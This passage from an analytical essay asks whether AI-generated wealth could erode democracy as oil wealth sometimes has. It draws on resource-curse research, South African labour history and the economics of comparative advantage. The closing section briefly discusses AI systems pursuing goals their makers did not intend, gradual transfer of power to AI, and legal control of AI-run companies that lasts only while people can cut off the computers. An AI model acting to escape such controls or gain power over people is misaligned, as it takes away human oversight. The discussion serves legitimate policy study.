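Political scientists disagree about whether oil weakens democracy. Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo replied in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that such comparisons confuse the effect of oil with the effects of other differences between countries. They followed countries over long periods, in some cases starting in the nineteenth century,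 and found that growing resource income did not generally make them less democratic.

Ross and Jørgen Andersen answered in 2014 that oil began to harm democracy only in the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries. Before then, foreign companies had kept much of the profit. If Ross and Andersen are right, the effect depends on who receives the money. Private companies collect most AI income and governments get only the taxes on it, so the comparison with oil states would fit better if governments owned the AI companies or taxed them heavily. While companies keep most of the profit, they, rather than governments, have less reason to need the public.

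Oil-rich dictatorships also differ greatly from one another. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two countries that had similar resource income per person. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Irwin and colleagues are therefore wrong to list Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty.

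Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threats rulers faced. Oman's sultan was fighting a left-wing rebellion in the south when he began to expand public services. This fits the arithmetic above, in which grants are a cheap way to prevent a revolt that might succeed. Omanis got clinics and schools but not the power to choose their government. Drago and Laine doubt that such concessions would last, because rulers could return to repression and AI would help them detect threats early.

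Norway kept both its democracy and its oil wealth, but it had a stable democracy and a capable civil service before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already fairly democratic did not. In a model described by Princeton University, regions with more education and stronger social ties before extraction begins are also more likely to escape the resource curse. In the same model, an outside shock can push even a diversified economy into dependence on one resource, and the economy may struggle to recover. On this evidence, rich democracies have better prospects than dictatorships, but they could still become less democratic if AI income grew quickly.

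### Would some human work stay scarce?

Machines have strengthened workers before, including semi-skilled Black workers in South African factories (Webster 2023), but those machines needed operators. Amodei expects AI to leave fewer gaps for people to fill, because companies look for each model's weaknesses and train the next one to overcome them.

Amodei also considers the argument from comparative advantage, which holds that people would still find work even if machines did everything better. Suppose a machine can give ten haircuts an hour and a person can give one. Hiring the person for an hour frees a tenth of an hour of machine time for more valuable work. If machine time rents for 1 rand an hour, the hairdresser can earn at most 10 cents an hour. If it is so scarce that it rents for 1,000 rand, the hairdresser can earn up to 100 rand. People would therefore keep decent wages only if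 owners could not add machines quickly. Amodei thinks AI could become so productive that even small costs of dealing with people would make hiring them pointless.

He is less certain about work that customers want a human to do, such as care or therapy, but doubts that it could employ nearly everyone. Drago and Laine add that parents may want human teachers, but the government would have less reason to pay for schools. Small groups of scarce workers might also bargain mainly for themselves, as white miners did in South Africa.

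Kulveit and colleagues show a simplified path in which wages rise while machines take over some tasks, then collapse before machines can do all of them. On that path, workers would have the most leverage shortly before they lost it, and rising wages would make the danger harder to see. But the timing depends on continued technical progress, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues and similar writers for assuming that nothing will interrupt it. Slower progress would give people longer to use their leverage.

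### Would rights outlast the need for workers?

South African voters kept their rights, and won more social grants, while the gold mines shed workers. Pensioners in many democracies also win favourable policies by voting, though they have no labour to withdraw. Parties still want their votes, and courts and officials are used to obeying election results.

In 1936, Parliament removed Africans from the Cape's common voters' roll even though the mines and farms relied heavily on African labour. Africans had too few votes to prevent this and could not stop production on a large scale. Later generations kept their rights when their labour was needed less. Whether people keep their rights seems to depend less on whether their labour is needed than on whether those who might take the rights away need their support.

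South Africa's example has limits, though, because its employers still need millions of workers, and its soldiers, judges and tax collectors are human. Nobody has observed a democracy in which almost no one's work was needed. Rights might survive in such a democracy for decades because institutions change slowly, but Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to face fewer consequences for eroding those rights.

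### Human owners and AI systems with power

So far, the rulers in this argument have been people who own the machines. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) distinguish harm done by people using AI, harm done by AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend, and shifts in power caused by the combined effect of many decisions. Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with the third, and think people could hand much of their power to AI systems without anyone intending it.

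Human owners of the machines can be afraid, quarrel, or accept a deal. F. W. de Klerk's government accepted a deal, and the white minority went on living in the same country. Spreading ownership more widely would also help if the danger came from a few rich people. It would help much less if AI systems made the decisions, because the owners might then be as easy to ignore as everyone else.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of company that people would own but AI systems would run. The company would be legally responsible for what its AI systems did, and courts could fine it or take its assets. The paper argues that the AI systems would have reason to obey because they would need money and computing power to achieve their goals. This would give people leverage that did not depend on their labour, but only as long as they controlled the courts and could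 cut off the computers. They could lose that control while still owning the companies.
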